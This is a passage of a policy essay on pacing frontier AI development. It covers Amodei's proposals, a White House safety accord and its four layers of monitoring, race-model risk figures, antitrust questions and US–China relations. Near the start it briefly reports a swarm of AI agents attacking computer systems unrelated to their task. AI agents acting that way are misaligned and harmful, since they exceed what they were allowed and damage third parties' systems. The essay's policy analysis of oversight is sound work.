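In September, the head of Anthropic joined the call. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for a change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly that summer, and a swarm of AI agents in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thinks that proposals to slow down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. With today's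 models, an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
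3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for its rivals. It makes sense to start with evaluators because a limit on speed would need them, although they do not slow anyone down themselves. A company also risks much less by being the only one to admit evaluators than by being the only one to slow down.

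The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
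2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text allows that laws might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

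The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan expects the race to continue unchanged, since each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. The audits might still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If every lab in the model has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in a race falls from 75% to 53.6%. The labs offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1%.

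The accord provides the monitors that Ostrom's conditions call for, but not the penalties. The monitors report to each company's own board, and the companies don't have to publish the results. A farmer in Valencia can see whether a neighbour has taken too much water, but a lab may not learn what another lab's auditor found. Labs would therefore find it hard to use these audits to hold each other to an agreement on speed.

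In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". If the problem is a race, a law fits it better than the voluntary accord does, because a law could bind companies that would never have volunteered.

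Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Labs would raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

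Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures for perplexity and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it. He also argued that it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That might make a model much better at long projects without making it any better at predicting text. The households of Törbel had an easier problem because they were limiting cows, which are hard to disguise. Still, two leading rivals were now discussing how to measure a limit, which they would have to settle before any agreement could work.

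### What governments have said

Governments have mostly agreed on principles. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law.

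The United States and China have sent mixed signals. After a summit in September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A few days after the White House accord, a headline in The Star read *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account called for AI to stay under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

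None of these statements limits speed or provides a way to verify a limit, so they could not hold back two countries in a race. They may still help if the countries are in a coordination game, where each would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. A channel for communicating about incidents is the most practical part, because it can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

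### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

Many critics suspect that the companies asking for limits want to protect their own position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf argues that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which is ahead, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

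In Gan's model, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. A rule that slows everyone equally would probably preserve much of that advantage, but a ceiling on capability would reduce it, because the leader has to wait at the ceiling while its rivals catch up. A leading company that supports a ceiling therefore gives up some of its lead. However, several labs may then be level when the ceiling rises, and in the 2016 race model by Armstrong and his colleagues, close races are the most dangerous. Raising the ceiling in small steps, each depending on proof of adequate safeguards, would reduce this problem.

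Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but the law requires banks to admit those supervisors and backs them with large fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf expects the arrangement to resemble Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

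This is a good argument against voluntary monitoring, but it supports monitoring by the state. Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators at the other leading companies, and the November proposals would make evaluators a legal requirement. The remaining disagreement is mainly about who writes that law. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products do.

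### Antitrust law

Agreements between competitors to do less are usually illegal, for good reason. If the four payroll firms agreed to release new features more slowly, customers could not easily tell whether the firms wanted to reduce payslip errors or raise prices. AI companies already face this legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit filed about a week after Amodei's first essay alleges that the four AI companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed their paying subscribers.

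AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and for exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

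Companies that ask for both a law that binds them all and permission to bind each other may still be sincere, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma would want either and might reasonably pursue both. But the same request would also suit companies that wanted to form a cartel, so the request alone isn't enough to tell which they are.

An antitrust exemption may not be necessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. Gan notes that American authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, and suggests treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. It is less clear whether a joint slowdown would qualify.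 In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether coordinating the release of new capabilities for safety is ordinary cooperation or needs special protection.

The simplest answer is for the government to set the limit. A company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals, so it needs no antitrust exemption, and officials rather than competitors decide how strict the limit should be. This takes longer than a private agreement and requires a government that wants to act. In the meantime, companies could at least share safety research and agree on how to measure capability, neither of which restricts anyone's output.

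### Rivals abroad

A national rule does not bind foreign companies. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. He wants the United States to maintain its controls on exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last, and why a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

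Even if the danger is as great as Amodei fears, a country can still slow down alone to a limited extent. If American labs are 12 months ahead of their closest foreign rival and the rival keeps going at full speed, they can add up to 12 months to their own development without being overtaken. In Gan's main example, a common rule with that time limit reduces the risk from American labs from 75% to 47%. Reducing it further to 5.8% would take more time than their lead allows, so the foreign rival would have to slow down too. Using the full 12 months would also use up the labs' lead, and the rival's own work might still cause a catastrophe.

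The Montreal Protocol is one possible model for bringing a rival into an agreement. Its trade restrictions hurt countries that stayed out, and they ended when a country joined. Export controls on AI chips slow China down, but they give it no reason to accept limits if the controls will stay in place either way. A closer equivalent would offer China access to chips in return for inspections and a shared limit on AI development. China might take the chips and then break the agreement, so the offer would make sense only if inspectors could detect a violation before the chips gave China a decisive advantage.
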